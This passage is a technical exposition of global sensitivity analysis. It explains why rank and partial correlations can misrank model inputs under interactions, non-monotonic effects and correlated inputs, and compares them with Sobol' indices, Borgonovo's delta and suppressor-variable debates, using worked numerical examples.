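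An example from Plischke (2013), *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, shows the size of the change. The model is Y = exp(X1 + 2X2), with independent standard normal inputs. Plischke gives the exact first-order index of each input (the share of variance due to that input alone) and the total index (which also includes its interactions). Taking logarithms turns the model into X1 + 2X2, which has no interactions. The last column follows from the standard formula for the Spearman correlation of normal variables.

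| Input | First-order index of Y | Total index of Y | Either index of log Y | Squared Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.012 | 0.637 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 0.364 | 0.988 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The interaction of X1 and X2 accounts for 62% of the variance on the original scale, whereas two separate linear effects account for 97% of the variance on ranks. Neither rank figure estimates any quantity in the first two columns. An analyst who read 0.19 as X1's share of the output's variance would overstate its effect alone by a factor of 16 and understate its effect with interactions by a factor of three.

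The gap widens quickly with more inputs. If Y is the exponential of the sum of d independent standard normal inputs, the shares due to single inputs add up as follows:

| Number of inputs | Original output: sum of first-order indices | Ranks: sum of squared Spearman correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54% | 95% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 92% |

With ten inputs, interactions account for almost all the variance of the output, but a rank regression with an R² of 0.92 does not reveal them.

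Saltelli and Sobolʹ describe their approach as heuristic and based on practical examples. The trend has exceptions. For example, ranking the sum of two uniform inputs creates a slight interaction between them. But the exceptions are mild, and models that multiply their inputs are common.

Qian and Mahdi list PRCC, but not Spearman correlation, as able to handle interactions. Their reason is unclear, since the regressions used to compute a PRCC include the rank of each input but no products of ranks. They therefore give no information on whether one input's effect depends on the value of another.

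### When ranking reverses the order

Rank correlation can put the inputs in the wrong order of contribution to the output variance, even when the model is exactly linear. Suppose flood damage in millions of euros is Y = X1 + 20X2, where X1 is the damage from rainfall, uniform between 0 and 10, and X2 is 1 if an embankment fails and 0 otherwise. The embankment fails with probability 0.1, independently of the rainfall.

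| Input | Share of variance | Pearson | Spearman | PRCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rainfall X1 | 19% | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Failure X2 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Failure produces four-fifths of the variance, but it comes second on both rank coefficients. A failure can affect the ranking only by moving a run into the top tenth. If it cost 2 billion euros instead of 20 million, its share of the variance would be nearly 100%, but every rank coefficient in the table would stay the same.

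A small change to the example gives an input that acts mainly through an interaction. The embankment now fails only if the river is high and a gate is stuck. These conditions are independent, each has a probability of 0.1, and a failure now costs 200 million. The gate's total index is 0.89, so on average 89% of the variance would remain if the analyst knew everything except the state of the gate. Its Pearson correlation with damage is 0.30, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.05, which in 100 runs is half a standard error from zero. Its PRCC is higher than its Spearman correlation, at 0.27, but rainfall's PRCC is 0.98. More than a third of samples of 100 runs would contain no failure, and no coefficient calculated from those samples could reveal the danger.

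The correct ranking of inputs is seldom known for a real simulator. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea (2008), in *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal*, describe a model of radioactive iodine moving through three layers of rock, with six inputs and 60 runs. A regression on the raw values had an R² of 0.47 and ranked porosity first, then the vertical permeability of the bottom layer, then the permeability of the top layer. A regression on ranks had an R² of 0.90 and reversed the order of the two permeabilities. The raw order deserves little trust, because the coefficients for the permeabilities were 0.35 and −0.29, a difference in size that 60 runs can easily produce by chance, and the regression missed more than half the variance. A regression with logarithms of the output and of every input except porosity had an R² of 0.91 and gave the same top three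 as the rank regression. This agreement is good evidence about which inputs most affect the order of magnitude of the release, which may be what a safety analyst wants to know, but it doesn't settle which input contributes most to the variance of the release itself.

### The case for ranks

The best reason to use ranks is that variance can be a very poor summary of a long-tailed output. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, ran a model of a repository for high-level waste 3,000 times. The 25 highest peak doses, 0.83% of the runs, made up half of the variance. Any measure based on that variance depends largely on those 25 runs, and another sample would have a different 25. In Plischke's example, estimates of the first-order and total indices did not converge when computed from the raw output, but did after a log or rank transform.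 Ranks limit the influence of an extreme run because the highest output is only one place above the next.

Ranks also work when the data include zeros, which have no logarithm. Only 491 of Becker's 3,000 runs released any radiation, so the other 2,509 would tie at zero and share the average rank of 1,255.

But ranks give the order of harmless doses as much weight as the order of dangerous ones. Becker objects to logarithms for a similar reason, since a factor of two near the legal limit can matter more than a factor of a thousand far below it. Becker's own transformations, such as log₂(1 + y/a), where y is the dose and a is a chosen threshold, compress high values and send very low ones close to zero. They also changed the ranking of inputs in a second model, of a repository in an abandoned salt mine. Before transformation, the rate at which the sealed waste area closes up was the leading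 input for most of the simulated period, with a first-order index of up to 0.2. After transformation, the leading input was the initial permeability of the seal, at 0.30 to 0.38, and the closure rate never exceeded 0.12. Choosing a scale means deciding which differences in dose matter, which is a question more for radiologists than for statisticians.

Another argument for PRCC is that it takes relatively few model runs, because one sample serves for all the inputs. Sorokin, Sorokina and Armstrong (2018) made a form of PRCC the default in *RKappa*, their software for simulating large networks of interacting molecules, because it needs only a moderate number of simulations. By comparison, Castaings, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Strategies in Density-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, cite a figure of N(k + 2) runs for the first-order and total indices of k independent inputs, where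 N is the sample size. Ten inputs and a sample of 1,000 would take 12,000 runs. The argument is now weaker for first-order indices, since Becker estimated them from a single ordinary sample with a fast algorithm, but it still holds for total indices.

Unlike shares of variance, rank coefficients also have a sign. In the iodine model, the PRCC of the top layer's permeability was −0.86, so a more permeable top layer went with a lower peak concentration. Rank coefficients also suit questions about order. If a planner wants to know what makes one site rank above another, but not by how much, the output's rank is the quantity of interest, and the conclusions don't need to hold on the original scale.

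### Measures that do not depend on the scale

An alternative is to choose a measure that is invariant to monotonic transformations of the output. *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* (Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues, 2014) studies such measures. With these measures, an input has the same importance for Y as for log Y, the square root of a positive Y, or any other transformation that preserves (or exactly reverses) the order of the outputs. First-order and total indices lack this invariance, as Plischke's example shows.

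One measure that passes is Borgonovo's delta. It compares the distribution of the output before and after an analyst learns the value of an input:

δi = ½ E[∫ |fY(y) − fY|Xi(y)| dy]

Here fY is the probability density of the output, fY|Xi is its density when Xi is known, and E averages over the values of Xi. Half the area between the two curves is the largest change in the probability of any event, such as "the dose exceeds the limit". Taking the logarithm of the output turns this event into "the log dose exceeds the log limit", which has the same probability, so delta stays the same. As Castaings and colleagues note, delta lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the input and output are independent. A related measure uses the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions and is invariant for the same reason.

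Invariance is useful in computation. In numerical experiments by Borgonovo and colleagues, transforming the output made estimates converge that otherwise would not have, for both invariant and non-invariant measures. But only an invariant measure lets the analyst compute on the convenient scale and report the result for the original one. Doing this with other measures may lead to wrong conclusions. Castaings and colleagues add an argument from decision theory. If a policymaker prefers more of an output to less but can't say how much more each extra unit is worth, an invariant measure gives the same ranking whatever those units are worth.

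Increasing transformations of the output, such as taking log Y, do not change Spearman correlation or PRCC because they preserve the ranks of Y. The problem Saltelli and Sobolʹ describe arises when analysts use these measures to draw conclusions about variance. Delta's advantage is that it responds to any kind of dependence, including effects that change direction.

However, no invariant measure can depend on the size of the differences between outputs. In the flood example, delta is 1 for rainfall, because knowing the rainfall leaves only two possible damage figures, and 0.18 for embankment failure. The measure based on cumulative distributions gives about 0.68 for rainfall and 0.18 for embankment failure. Both measures rank rainfall first, as the rank coefficients do, and both would stay the same if a failure cost 2 billion euros. An insurer who pays for the damage should use a measure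 that depends on the amount.

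## Non-monotonic effects and interactions

Ranking makes a curved relationship linear only if the relationship is monotonic. When the output falls and then rises as an input increases, or when one input determines whether another raises or lowers the output, raw and rank coefficients both fail to measure importance, and more model runs do not help. These failures occur even when all the inputs are independent.

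### The best line and the best curve

Suppose an analyst averages the output over all runs that share a value x of the input Xi. Repeating this for every x traces a curve, m(x) = E[Y | Xi = x], which is the mean output given that input. No other prediction of Y from Xi alone has a smaller squared error. The output's variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xi]) + E[Var(Y | Xi)]

The first part measures how much the curve rises and falls, and the second is the average scatter around it. The first-order index is the first part as a share of the whole:

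Si = Var(E[Y | Xi])/Var(Y)

It is therefore the R² of the best-fitting curve through a scatterplot of Y against Xi, just as r² is the R² of the best-fitting straight line. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the measure to Karl Pearson, who called it the correlation ratio in 1905.

A straight line is one of the possible curves, so the best line cannot beat the best curve, and r² never exceeds Si. A little algebra gives the size of the gap. The scatter around m(x) averages zero at every x, so it adds nothing to the covariance, and Cov(Xi, Y) = Cov(Xi, m(Xi)). Putting this into the formula for r² gives

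r² = Corr(Xi, m(Xi))² × Si

The two are equal if m(x) is a straight line, and both are zero if that line is flat. If m(x) is not a straight line, r² is smaller, and it is zero if the best-fitting line through the curve is horizontal, however much the curve rises and falls.

This bound holds even for correlated inputs, and the gap also appears in real data. Paruolo and colleagues studied the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, whose overall score is a weighted average of six indicators. A straight line fitted to recruiters' opinions explained 45% of the variance in the scores of 400 universities, while a smooth curve explained 54%.

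### The same curve over a different range

How much of Si the correlation misses depends on the input's range as well as the function. If Y = X² and X is uniform over a range with centre c and half-width h, then r² = 15c²/(15c² + h²).

| Range of X | Correlation of X and X² | First-order index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| −0.5 to 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| −0.8 to 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

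The first and last rows have identical output distributions because squaring removes the sign, yet the correlation is nearly perfect in one and zero in the other.

Input ranges are often a matter of judgement. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven methods to three environmental simulators and found the choice of ranges particularly critical. Some input combinations in their crop model produced plants with implausible leaf areas, so they narrowed the ranges and reran the model. Every variance-based measure changes when the ranges change, as the three-input sum showed. With correlation, widening a range past a turning point can also make an influential input seem irrelevant.

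### Splitting the variance

The first-order index handles any curve but considers one input at a time. To include joint effects, Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes the model as a sum of pieces. With two independent inputs, the pieces are

Y = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f12(X1, X2)

Here f0 is the mean output, f1(X1) is E[Y | X1] − f0, f2 is the same for X2, and the interaction f12 is the remainder. Each piece except f0 averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This makes the pieces uncorrelated, so their variances sum to Var(Y). Dividing each variance by Var(Y) gives the Sobol' indices, which sum to 1. The indices for single inputs are called first-order indices.

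With d inputs there are 2^d − 1 indices, or 1,023 for ten inputs, which is too many to estimate or to read. Analysts therefore usually report one more number per input, the total index, which adds up every index that involves Xi:

STi = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)]/Var(Y)

This is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if an analyst knew every other input. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) proves that it also equals the fall in R² when the best possible predictor is built without Xi. The total indices of all the inputs can sum to more than 1, because an interaction counts once for each input in it.

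The difference between the two indices is the share due to interactions. Sobol′ gives the example of a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If the interaction index is much larger than both first-order indices, compounds containing both elements probably play an important role, which a ranking by first-order index would not show.

An analyst can also safely ignore an input whose total index is near zero, but a small correlation offers no such guarantee. If the analyst fixes an input at a random value in its range, the resulting squared error, as a share of the output's variance, has at least an even chance of being less than three times the input's total index.

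### A function with a known answer

The Ishigami function is a common benchmark because its indices have exact formulas:

Y = sin x1 + 7 sin² x2 + 0.1 x3⁴ sin x1

All three inputs are uniform between −π and π. Averaging over two inputs at a time gives the mean output given the third:

- Given x1, the mean is 3.5 + 2.95 sin x1, because x3⁴ averages π⁴/5, or about 19.5, and 7 sin² x2 averages 3.5. The variance of this curve is 4.35.
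- Given x2, it is 7 sin² x2, because sin x1 averages zero. The variance is 49/8, or about 6.13.
- Given x3, it is 3.5 for every value of x3, so the variance is zero.

The only other term is the interaction of x1 and x3, 0.1(x3⁴ − 19.5) sin x1, which has a variance of 3.37. The three variances sum to 13.84, which agrees with the formula in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025).

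The covariance of x1 with sin x1 is exactly 1, so the covariance of x1 with Y is 2.95. Dividing by the standard deviations of x1 and Y, 1.81 and 3.72, gives a correlation of 0.44. The correlations of x2 and x3 with Y are zero by symmetry, since changing the sign of either input leaves Y the same.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Pearson correlation | Squared correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
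| x1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| x2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

x2 has the largest first-order index but zero correlation with the output. Its Spearman correlation is also zero because the symmetry applies to ranks too. Even for x1, which has a moderate correlation, a straight line captures only 61% of the first-order index because it fits a full sine wave poorly.

The zero correlation for x2 is due entirely to its range. If x2 ran only from 0 to π/2, sin² x2 would rise steadily from 0 to 1 with the same mean and variance. The first-order index of x2 would still be 0.44, but its correlation with the output would be 0.66, the highest of the three inputs.

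A scatterplot shows more than any of these coefficients. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) plots the output against x3 and marks the mean in each of a series of bins. The means lie on a flat line, but the standard deviation of the output rises from about 2.6 when x3 is zero to 8.0 when x3 is at either end of its range. So x3 affects how uncertain the output is without affecting its mean.

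### Searching for patterns in bins

Helton and Davis tried several tests that don't assume a linear or monotonic relationship. Each first divides an input's range into five intervals of equal probability. The test of common means checks whether the average output differs between intervals by more than chance would explain. The test of common locations does the same with the ranks of the outputs, and the test of common medians compares how many runs in each interval lie above the overall median. The test of statistical independence also divides the output into five intervals and checks whether the runs are spread over the resulting 25 cells as they would be if input and output were unrelated.

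Their first non-monotonic problem multiplies eight factors, one per input:

Y = g1 × g2 × … × g8, where gi = (|4xi − 2| + ai)/(1 + ai)

Each input is uniform between 0 and 1. Each factor is V-shaped, with its lowest point at ½ and a mean of 1. A larger ai makes the V shallower. The values of ai are 0, 1, 4.5 and 9 for the first four inputs and 99 for the rest. Because each V is symmetric, every input's true correlation with the output is zero, for both raw values and ranks. The table gives exact first-order indices, calculated from the variance of each factor, beside Helton and Davis's p-values from 1,000 runs.

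| Input | First-order index | Correlation, p-value | Rank correlation, p-value | Common means, p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0.716 | 0.76 | 0.97 | < 0.0001 |
| x2 | 0.179 | 0.66 | 0.94 | < 0.0001 |
| x3 | 0.024 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.0001 |
| x4 | 0.007 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.0045 |
| x7 | 0.00007 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Neither correlation test found any of the eight inputs significant, with 100 runs or with 1,000. Both ranked x7 first by p-value, although it accounts for less than 0.01% of the variance. Rank correlation put x1 last. With only 100 runs, all four bin-based tests detected x1, and all except the independence test detected x2.

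The test of common means works because the average output in each bin roughly approximates the curve m(x). For x1, the true averages in the five bins are 1.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6. Their variance is 0.288, or 62% of the output's variance of 0.465, compared with the exact index of 72%. The ten-point difference is variation in the curve within the bins. This loss is modest for a V-shaped curve, but if a curve completed one full wave in every bin, all five averages would be equal and the test would not detect the effect.

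On the Ishigami function, correlation and rank correlation detected x1 but missed x2 with both 100 and 1,000 runs, while every bin-based test detected x2 with 100 runs. No test detected x3 with 100 runs. With 1,000, the independence test gave a p-value below 0.0001 for x3, and Helton and Davis credit only this test with identifying it. Their table also lists p-values between 0.016 and 0.044 for x3 from the tests of correlation, rank correlation, common means and common locations, but these are best read as chance results. The output is distributed symmetrically around 3.5 whatever the value of x3, so its mean, median and average rank are constant and these four tests have no real effect to detect. Their p-values also come from the same 1,000 runs, so they are not independent evidence.

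The remaining problem has a continuous input, x1, between −1 and 1, and a whole-number input, x2, from 1 to 5. The value of x2 selects one of five curves in x1 (the first five Legendre polynomials), which range from a straight line to a curve that changes direction four times. Each curve averages zero, so x2 has a first-order index of 0, but its total index is 0.8. With 1,000 runs, only the independence test detected the effect of x2.

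### Pure interaction

The independence test can find x3 in the Ishigami function because x3 affects the spread of the output. With some interactions, however, the output is independent of each input taken alone. In the earlier example of Y = X1 × X2, with each input equally likely to be −1 or +1, Y equals X2 when X1 = 1 and −X2 when X1 = −1. In both cases Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so it is independent of X1, and likewise of X2.

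Both first-order indices are zero, the interaction index is 1, and both total indices are 1. Correlation, the bin-based tests, Borgonovo's delta and any other measure computed from one input at a time can't detect either input. Partial correlation doesn't help either. Adding the product X1X2 to a linear regression would raise R² from 0 to 1, but the analyst has to think of including it. With twenty inputs, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, and checking pairs wouldn't reveal a product of three such inputs, because each pair is as uninformative as each input alone.

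Exact zeros like these depend on perfect balance, which is rare in practice. If X2 were +1 with probability 0.6, the correlation between X1 and Y would be 0.2, which would be barely detectable with 100 runs. The squared correlation would be only 0.04, even though X1's total index would still be 1.

### What a low R² catches

All of these failures show up as a low R² in a linear regression on all the inputs. In a large sample, R² is 0.19 for the Ishigami function and zero for both the eight-input product and the ±1 product. According to the manual for a sensitivity-analysis program, *SimLab 1.1, Software for Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis, tool for sound modelling*, the validity of regression and correlation measures depends on how well the regression fits. Newman and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that R² should be at least 0.7 for ranking inputs by regression coefficients. They got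 0.89 for river flow on one day in a water-quality model, but describe this as somewhat exceptional among their outputs. When R² was too low, they tried adding squares and products of the inputs, which often raised it only slightly.

For a simulator without noise, R² also limits how wrong the ranking can be. With independent inputs, R² is the sum of the squared correlations. The rest of the variance, 1 − R², consists of all the curvature and all the interactions. In the worst case, every bit of it involves the same input, so

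ri² ≤ Si ≤ STi ≤ ri² + (1 − R²)

Two inputs are therefore certainly in the right order if their squared correlations differ by more than 1 − R². At an R² of 0.7, that margin is 0.3, which is wide. For example, three inputs with purely linear effects could account for 25%, 25% and 20% of the variance while a fourth, with a U-shaped effect, accounts for 30%. The regression would pass the rule of thumb but rank the fourth input last, even though it is the most important.

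The cost of the dyke in Iooss and Lemaître's river model is a milder case. Their regression on 100 runs had an R² of 0.70, and they later estimated the Sobol' indices with a very large number of runs.

| Input | Squared SRC | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River flow | 0.25 | 0.355 | 0.482 |
| Downstream water level | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.229 |
| Smoothness of the river bed | 0.16 | 0.159 | 0.253 |
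| Bank level | 0.07 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Dyke height | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.181 |

The regression ranks dyke height below bank level, although dyke height's first-order index is three times as large and its total index nearly five times as large. Chance contributed to the error. The true squared correlation of bank level cannot exceed its first-order index of 0.038, so the estimate of 0.07 is too high, by an amount that is normal with 100 runs. But dyke height's 0.00 is mostly due to the cost falling and then rising as dyke height increases.

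Correlation can misorder the most important inputs even when a linear fit has an R² of 0.94. For Y = X1² + X2X3 + X4, with inputs between 0 and 1, Qian and Mahdi report first-order indices of 0.403 for X1 and 0.377 for X4. The true correlations of X1 and X4 with Y are identical, because the best straight line through X1² on that range has a slope of 1, the same as X4's. In their sample, X4 had the slightly higher correlation, at 0.62 to 0.61. Few decisions would depend on so small a difference, and when R² is high, the remaining mistakes are generally small.

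A low R² does not prove that a ranking is wrong or show which input is responsible. The six-input exponential function had an R² of 0.80, with interactions producing 18% of its variance, yet its correlations correctly ranked X1 first. For an observed outcome, a low R² may just reflect noise that no input could explain. A high R² is less reassuring on ranks than on raw values, because ranking can hide interactions. The SimLab manual recommends rank coefficients for models that are nonlinear but additive (without interactions). This recommendation is too broad, because x2 in the Ishigami function has no interactions and its rank correlation is still zero.

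Linear measures may work better on real simulators than on test functions. Newman and colleagues found that their methods, including linear regression, generally ranked inputs similarly on all three simulators. But subject experts had already narrowed the lists to between six and 13 inputs and adjusted the ranges, so the result provides little evidence about a first pass over dozens of poorly understood inputs.

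### Estimating the indices by pick-freeze

Sobol′ considers the definition of the indices more or less evident and the algorithm for estimating them the real breakthrough. The difficulty is that Var(E[Y | Xi]) seems to require many runs at each of many values of Xi. The algorithm, now called pick-freeze, avoids this by running the model in pairs. The two runs of a pair share the value of Xi, and every other input gets a fresh random value in the second run. Given Xi, the two outputs Y and Y′ are then independent with the same mean m(Xi), so the average of their product is the average of m(Xi)². Subtracting the squared overall mean gives

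Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | Xi])

The total index uses pairs that share everything except Xi. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs, divided by Var(Y), is STi.

The ±1 product illustrates both formulas. If the two runs share X1 but not X2, their outputs agree half the time, so their covariance and the first-order index of X1 are both zero. If they share X2 but not X1, their outputs differ by 0 half the time and by 2 otherwise. The squared difference averages 2, and half of that gives X1 a total index of 1.

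For all d inputs together, the procedure is:

1. Draw two independent samples, A and B, of n input combinations each, and run the model on both.
2. For each input, make a copy of A in which that input's values come from B, and run the model on the copy.
3. Estimate the first-order index from B and the copy, which share only that input, and the total index from A and the copy, which share all the others.

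This takes n(d + 2) runs, and n must be large. In the ±1 product, the estimate of a first-order index whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 1/√n, so a standard error of 0.01 requires n = 10,000. Iooss and Lemaître likewise report that an uncertainty of 10% usually requires around 10,000 runs per input, although spreading the input values more evenly can sometimes cut this tenfold. For the Ishigami function, *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* used 25,000 runs, and its first-order indices summed to 0.768, close to the exact 0.756.

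That many runs is easy with a formula but impossible with a simulator that takes an hour per run. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* that with 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs, pick-freeze leaves a sample of ten for each first-order index. Pick-freeze also needs runs at specially chosen inputs, so it cannot use an existing dataset, whereas their rank-based method estimates first-order indices from one ordinary sample.

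Another way to save runs is to fit a fast approximation of the simulator, called a metamodel, and apply pick-freeze to that. Iooss and Lemaître fitted one to 100 runs of the dyke-cost model, using Gaussian process regression, which draws a flexible surface through the known outputs. It predicted left-out runs with a Q² of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for a linear regression. They then evaluated the metamodel 70 million times, which took negligible computing time. It gave dyke height a first-order index of 0.139, compared with 0.125 from the model itself, and its total indices were all within a fifth of the model's. So 100 runs were enough to reveal the effect of dyke height, even though a linear regression on a sample of that size had given it a coefficient of zero.

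## What correlated inputs do to the rankings

So far the inputs have mostly been independent, and the failures have come from the shape of the function. Correlation between inputs causes failures even if the model is exactly linear and the sample is very large. An input that has no effect can score highly because it is correlated with one that does, and two important inputs can both score close to zero because either could replace the other.

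### Two inputs and one correlation

Take the model Y = b1X1 + b2X2 + e. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the noise e has variance σ² and no correlation with either input. The variance of the output is

V = b1² + b2² + 2rb1b2 + σ²

The covariance of X1 with Y is b1 + rb2, since X1 has covariance 1 with itself and r with X2. The Pearson correlation is therefore

Pearson = (b1 + rb2)/√V

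For the other two coefficients, regress X1 on X2. The slope is r, so the residual is X1 − rX2, with variance 1 − r². Its covariance with Y is b1(1 − r²). Dividing by the standard deviations of the residual and of Y gives

Semi-partial = b1√(1 − r²)/√V

Partial correlation also removes X2 from the output, which leaves b1(X1 − rX2) + e. This has variance b1²(1 − r²) + σ², so

Partial = b1√(1 − r²)/√[b1²(1 − r²) + σ²]

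The formulas for X2 are the same with the subscripts swapped. The Pearson correlation of X1 includes a term for the effect of X2, and this term grows with r. The other two measures have only X1's own slope in the numerator, multiplied by √(1 − r²), which shrinks towards zero as the inputs become more strongly correlated.

Suppose Y is the depth of a river, X1 is rainfall in its own valley, and X2 is rainfall in the next valley, none of which reaches the river. The slopes are 1 and 0, and the noise variance is 1. X2 has partial and semi-partial correlations of zero whatever r is. The rest depend on r:

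| Correlation r | Pearson, X1 | Pearson, X2 | Partial, X1 | Semi-partial, X1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

When the two rainfall inputs have a correlation of r = 0.9, the Pearson correlation with the output is 0.71 for the rain that feeds the river and 0.64 for the next valley's rain, so the second looks nearly as important as the first. The partial correlations are 0.40 and 0, which correctly show that the model uses only the rain that feeds the river.

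But partial correlation fails in a different way. Suppose the model is Y = X1 + X2 + 0.4X3 + e, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99, X3 is independent of both, and the noise variance is again 1. X1 and X2 together account for 77% of the output's variance and X3 for 3%.

| Input | Pearson | Partial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| X2 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| X3 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Partial correlation ranks X3 first, but an analyst who kept only X3 would lose nearly all of the model's predictive power, even though dropping X1 or X2 alone barely reduces it. Partial rank correlation has the same weakness because it adjusts for the other inputs in the same way.

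Correlated inputs also make the slopes harder to estimate. The variance of each slope is multiplied by the variance inflation factor, which is 1/(1 − r²) for two inputs. In the river example with 100 observations, the standard error of each slope is 0.10 if the inputs are independent, 0.23 at r = 0.9 and 0.71 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, we can barely tell from the data which valley feeds the river.

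### An uncorrelated input that the model needs

Now let Y be the change in a reservoir's water level, X1 the inflow and X2 the release through its gates. The slopes are 1 and −0.9, and the noise variance is 1. Operators open the gates when the inflow is high, so the inputs are correlated, with r = 0.9. Then V = 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 + 1 = 1.19, and the covariance of X2 with Y is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so the release is uncorrelated with the change in water level.

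A regression on inflow alone has an R² of 0.03, and adding the release raises it to 0.16. Partial correlation detects both inputs, at 0.40 for the inflow and −0.37 for the release. The regression's prediction is X1 − 0.9X2, which is the residual from regressing X1 on X2. The release is what statisticians call a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by removing the part of the inflow that the operators have already dealt with.

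Researchers, mostly those who study explanations of trained models, disagree about whether a suppressor deserves any importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important input as one with a statistical dependency on the quantity being predicted, which excludes a pure suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use the same definition and build on a 2014 argument by Haufe and others that even the weights of a linear model can mislead. The simplest example appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). One sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, x1 = s + d, and another records only the disturbance, x2 = d. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly, with weights of equal size, although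 x2 contains none of the signal.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct for this baseline. A doctor who reads that age is important may wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex only to remove its influence from another input.

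Pattern, one remedy that Haufe and colleagues favour, scores each input by its covariance with the model's prediction, so the suppressor gets zero. For a least-squares regression, though, that covariance equals the input's covariance with the output, because the regression's errors are uncorrelated with its inputs. Pattern is then the numerator of the Pearson correlation. In the river example, the rain that feeds the river scores 1 and the rain that doesn't scores 0.9, an error that partial correlation avoids.

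Wilming and colleagues also warn that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input, but this depends on the units. With two standardized inputs, the suppressor X2 has zero correlation with the output only if b2 = −rb1, so its slope is always smaller in magnitude than b1. When r is high, the two slopes are still close in magnitude.

An opposing requirement, called inclusion, is that an input with a non-zero slope should receive a non-zero share of importance. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, lists it among the common criteria for such measures. Anyone deciding which columns of a dataset to keep would want it, since deleting the suppressor makes predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every input a model uses in order to prune the rest, but they object to treating that list as evidence about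 the disease.

They also argue that changing a suppressor would not change the real outcome. This is true of age and the disease, but opening the reservoir's gates does lower the water. The release is uncorrelated with the level because the operators adjust it in response to the inflow, and a simulator of the reservoir that omitted the release would be wrong. Both situations can produce identical correlations, so coefficients computed from them do not distinguish a harmless correction from a real effect. The case for crediting the suppressor is much stronger for a simulator, where the slopes describe what happens when an input changes, than for an observed outcome.

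### Why the shares stop adding up

With independent inputs, the squared Pearson, semi-partial and standardized regression coefficients all divide R² among the inputs. Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Johnson indices in the context of linear regression with high-dimensional dependent inputs*, show what goes wrong with two correlated inputs by splitting the explained variance into parts:

- b1²(1 − r²), which only X1 can explain
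- b2²(1 − r²), which only X2 can explain
- r²(b1² + b2²) + 2rb1b2, the joint part

The squared semi-partial correlation of X1 counts only the part unique to X1, while the squared Pearson correlation also counts the joint part. The same holds for X2, so adding the two squared Pearson correlations counts the joint part twice, and adding the two squared semi-partial correlations leaves it out. In the river example at r = 0.9, the part unique to X1 is 0.095 of V, the part unique to X2 is 0, and the joint part is 0.405. These sum to the R² of 0.50, whereas the squared Pearson correlations sum to 0.905 and the squared semi-partial correlations to 0.095.

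Overlapping circles, which people often use to show these parts, cannot represent a suppressor because they cannot show a negative joint part. In the reservoir example, the unique parts are 0.160 and 0.129 and the joint part is −0.129, so the squared semi-partial correlations add up to more than R². The squared SRCs exceed R² by much more. They are 0.84 and 0.68, a total of 1.52 for a regression that explains 16% of the variance.

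The squared SRCs can also add up to too little. In one application, Clouvel and colleagues at the French electricity company EDF fitted a linear regression of the flux of neutrons that age a reactor vessel on the power of 25 fuel assemblies, many of them correlated. The squared SRCs accounted for only 75% of the output's variance.

The simplest repair is to multiply each SRC by the same input's Pearson correlation. These products add up to R², a property that Hoffman pointed out and Pratt later defended with axioms. But they can be negative. If the reservoir's release had a slope of −0.5 instead of −0.9, its share of R² would be −0.15 and the inflow's 0.41, for a total of 0.26. Grömping rejects the method for this reason, and even its advocates say a negative share should be investigated before drawing any conclusion.

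### Averaging over orders of entry

Another way to make the shares add up is to put the inputs into the regression one at a time and credit each with the rise in R² when it enters. These rises add up to the final R² and none can be negative, but they depend on the order of entry. If the river's own rainfall enters first, it gets 0.50 and the next valley's gets nothing. If the next valley's rainfall enters first, it gets 0.405 and the river's own gets the remaining 0.095.

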